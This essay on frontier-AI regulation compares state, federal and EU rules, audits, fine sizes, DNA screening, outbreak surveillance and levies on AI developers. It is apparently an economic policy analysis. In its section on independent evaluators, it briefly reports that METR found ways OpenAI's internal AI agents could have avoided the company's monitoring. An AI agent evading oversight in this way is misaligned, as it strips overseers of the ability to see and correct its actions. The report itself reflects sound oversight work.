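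New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York sets a stricter reporting deadline than California, giving developers 72 hours to report incidents. National Law Review reports that the agreed changes also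 included an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which would give New York staff to read what developers send.

### Checking what developers publish

From 2028, Illinois SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's requirements for frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with laws that rely on developers' own documents. The auditor must have proven competence in frontier AI safety and no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

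An auditor of this kind can discover that a promised filter doesn't exist or that nobody ran a promised test. The auditor is less likely to help if a company promised a weak filter and installed one, because the auditor checks the company mainly against its own framework. The law also forbids companies to operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a statement that names their owners and contacts. Companies that don't file face a penalty of $1,000 a day, but they can file without showing that their model is safe.

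The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire auditors before anyone decides what the auditors should check. If the standards cover biological misuse and require more than each company's existing policy, the accord could do more than the state laws. A company that ignored the standards would risk political trouble but no fine under the accord itself.

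Some evaluators already work inside the companies. Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to resident bank examiners and says Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

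Such access can reveal things that a published framework would not. In October METR reported ways OpenAI's internal AI agents could have avoided the company's monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. But METR can only publish, whereas bank examiners work for public authorities that can order a bank to change its practices. None of the four groups at OpenAI works mainly on biological weapons, so the arrangement may reveal more about misbehaving agents than about failing filters.

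### Who can stop a release?

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But under the EU's code of practice, companies choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Commission would probably have to argue that a company's criteria were inadequate before it could object to a release that met them.

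In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would bar companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be hard to prove for biological misuse, where the danger may be a 0.1% chance each year and the attacker is unknown. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

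| Rule | What it mainly does | When | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Informs | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Informs | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Informs; verifies from 2028 | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Verifies | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | None |
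| EU AI Act | Informs and verifies; can forbid | Enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### Are the fines large enough?

California's maximum of $1 million is one sixteen-millionth of the damage from a $16 trillion pandemic. It is also only a tenth of what American regulators would commonly spend to prevent a single death. But a fine for breaking a safety rule doesn't have to match the harm, because the state can impose it whether or not an attack happens. It has to exceed what the company saves by breaking the rule. If breaking the rule saves $c$ and the chance of paying the fine is $r$, the fine $F$ must satisfy

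$$F > \frac{c}{r}.$$

Suppose a developer promises the $300 million safeguard in its framework and then leaves it out. If the state has an even chance of both finding out and winning its case, the fine would have to exceed $600 million to deter this. The maximum fines in the state laws are far lower, as was New York's original maximum.

A European fine could be large enough to outweigh what a company saves by committing a violation. For a company with yearly revenue of $65 billion, which was Anthropic's annualized revenue in July 2026, a fine of 3% would be about $2 billion. That would be enough if the Commission caught and fined at least 15% of such violations.

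A company that breaks its own safety policy risks more than a fine. A public finding that it did so could drive away recruits and customers. The finding would also help someone suing over a death argue that the company had been careless, although Illinois's act does not itself give that person a right to sue. These consequences may be why a law with a $1 million fine changes what companies do. They follow only if someone discovers the violation, so Illinois's audits matter more than the size of its fines.

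### Useful research, small companies and foreign models

Safety rules can cause deaths if they hold back medicine. Suppose a safeguard prevents 100 expected deaths a year from attacks but slows biologists enough to cause 150 deaths a year by delaying treatments. Requiring it would then do more harm than good. The present laws pose little of this risk because they mainly require paperwork. A law that required filters would pose more, and would need to include a quick way for real researchers to get access. Governments could help by checking each researcher's identity and institution once, on behalf of all developers.

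Another objection is that regulation helps large companies. The $300 million safeguard would cost Anthropic about 0.5% of its revenue at July's rate, but three times the yearly revenue that Trout gave for the Canadian developer Cohere in 2025. State legislators responded by limiting most duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. This protects competition, but Shavell's analysis suggests that it exempts some of the companies that most need rules. A company with few assets has the least to lose in a lawsuit, so if it is also exempt from regulation, neither liability nor regulation gives it much reason to be careful.

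California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. It would be better to base requirements on what a model can do than on the size of the company. A small company would pay to have its model tested for dangerous abilities in biology, and would have to guard the model as any other company would only if the test found them.

Companies might also move to avoid a law, but even a single state can limit this. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" there, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A developer that moved its offices to another state or country would still have to comply, unless it gave up its customers in New York.

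That threat has little force against a foreign company that gives its model away. The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading American ones, so an attacker blocked by a good filter on an American model may be able to wait for an unguarded model with the same abilities. American rules would then only delay the danger, but the delay is still valuable, particularly if governments use it to build defences that work whichever model the attacker uses.

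### Who can reduce the harm most cheaply?

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a biological attack, that might be the developer, the firms that make DNA, or the public health authorities. The next table compares them using mostly invented figures. It assumes that an epidemic kills a million people, and that each year there is a 3% chance of a natural epidemic of that size and a 0.3% chance of a human-caused one.

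| Measure | Yearly cost | Effect | Expected deaths prevented each year | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safeguard | $300 million | Cuts the chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $3 million |
| Screening of DNA orders | $100 million | Cuts the chance of an attack by 2 in 10,000 | 200 | $500,000 |
| Earlier detection of outbreaks | $500 million | Cuts deaths in any epidemic by 5% | 1,650 | About $300,000 |

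All three would be worth buying if preventing a death is valued at $10 million. Earlier detection costs the least per death prevented, but 1,500 of the 1,650 deaths it prevents would come from natural epidemics. If a government counted only the 150 human-caused deaths, detection would cost $3.3 million per death prevented, the most of the three. A government that judges a public defence only by the risk from AI will therefore undervalue it.

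The value of each measure also depends on the others. If a filter and DNA screening each stop half of all attacks, and work independently, together they stop three quarters, so whichever is added second removes only a quarter of the original risk. A government with good screening could reasonably demand somewhat less of developers, but relying on a single measure would be risky because an attacker might find its weaknesses.

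Even if the cheapest way to prevent an attack is for a government to run the defence, the government could still charge developers for part of the cost.

### Screening DNA orders

Governments can require firms that make DNA to order to compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, the median expert estimated that, assuming highly capable AI, mandatory screening combined with safeguards on AI models would lower the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 1.5% to 0.4%.

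Companies that make synthetic DNA face much the same problem as AI developers. A company has to pay staff to screen orders and loses some sales to delay, but nearly all the protection goes to people outside the company. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, screen voluntarily and have held roughly 80% of the market, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen well. In 2023, MIT researchers sent 38 suppliers orders that should have raised an alarm, and 36 shipped the material.

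A legal duty to screen orders would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The main American policy, a 2024 White House framework, instead told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, which left privately funded buyers free to use other suppliers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would have the Commerce Department require all suppliers to screen orders. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a law on biotechnology.

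Mandatory screening would need to be tested, since the MIT result shows that a supplier's screening system can fail. It would also have to cover machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves. But open-weight models don't weaken screening the way they weaken rules for AI, because an attacker who needs made-to-order DNA still has to get it from somewhere, regardless of where the instructions came from.

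### Detecting and containing an outbreak

Disease surveillance comes closest to what economists call a public good. People benefit from stopping an epidemic early whether or not they paid for it, and protecting one person takes nothing from another. Private companies therefore have little reason to fund surveillance. Health agencies can get earlier warning of an outbreak by testing sewage, air travellers and hospital patients for unusual pathogens. If infections double every five days, responding 15 days earlier means there are an eighth as many infections when the response begins.

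The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs a national wastewater testing programme. The administration's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the programme's funding from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. The proposed $100 million saving was a third of the price of the safeguard in the examples above.

Vaccines arrive later but can end an epidemic. The United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Years of earlier research and large government orders helped. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, arguing that other types of vaccine were safer and protected more broadly. Critics pointed out that mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to redesign, which would matter most against a new pathogen.

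Protective equipment can help before anyone has identified the disease, because a good mask filters an unknown airborne virus as well as a familiar one. In early 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable respirators would reduce the number of masks needed. If each respirator cost $30 and lasted ten years, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, or $150 million a year. These workers could then keep food, power and hospitals running safely, which would reduce both deaths and economic loss.

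These defences have limits. Surveillance may miss an attack that doesn't spread from person to person, vaccines may not work, and people may refuse to wear masks. Only prevention can protect the first victims.

### Should developers help to pay?

The main argument for making developers contribute is Pigou's. If AI raises the chance of an epidemic, the extra spending on defence is a cost of AI, and AI's price should include it. Developers should contribute only for AI's share of the risk. Suppose that much more helpful models added 0.4 percentage points to a yearly risk of 3.3% from natural and other human causes. AI would then account for about 11% of the total risk. If the country spent $5 billion a year on the defences, developers would together owe about $540 million and taxpayers the rest.

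Such charges have precedents. American tobacco companies pay fees that help fund their federal regulator, and California spends part of a tobacco tax on teaching schoolchildren about the dangers of tobacco. Illinois will charge large AI developers their share of the state's cost of administering SB 315, but that money pays for oversight, not for masks or vaccines. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on AI could give regulators a steadier income than yearly budgets do. It could do the same for public health agencies, whose budgets tend to rise after an epidemic and fall when people forget it.

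Revenue would be a reasonable basis for the charge because the charge is meant to raise money. At July's rate of sales, a 1% charge would collect $650 million a year from Anthropic alone, more than five times the old budget for testing wastewater. It would not reward a developer for better filters, so it could not replace safety rules. Some executives might even feel that paying it had fulfilled their duty to the public.

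A levy could also leave the public no safer if the government spent the money on something else. Faivre and Cen note that revenue reliably goes to a particular purpose only if the law reserves it for that purpose. Congress could still reserve $650 million for epidemic defences and then cut its own spending on them by the same amount, so the law would also have to prevent cuts to existing budgets when the developers' money arrived.
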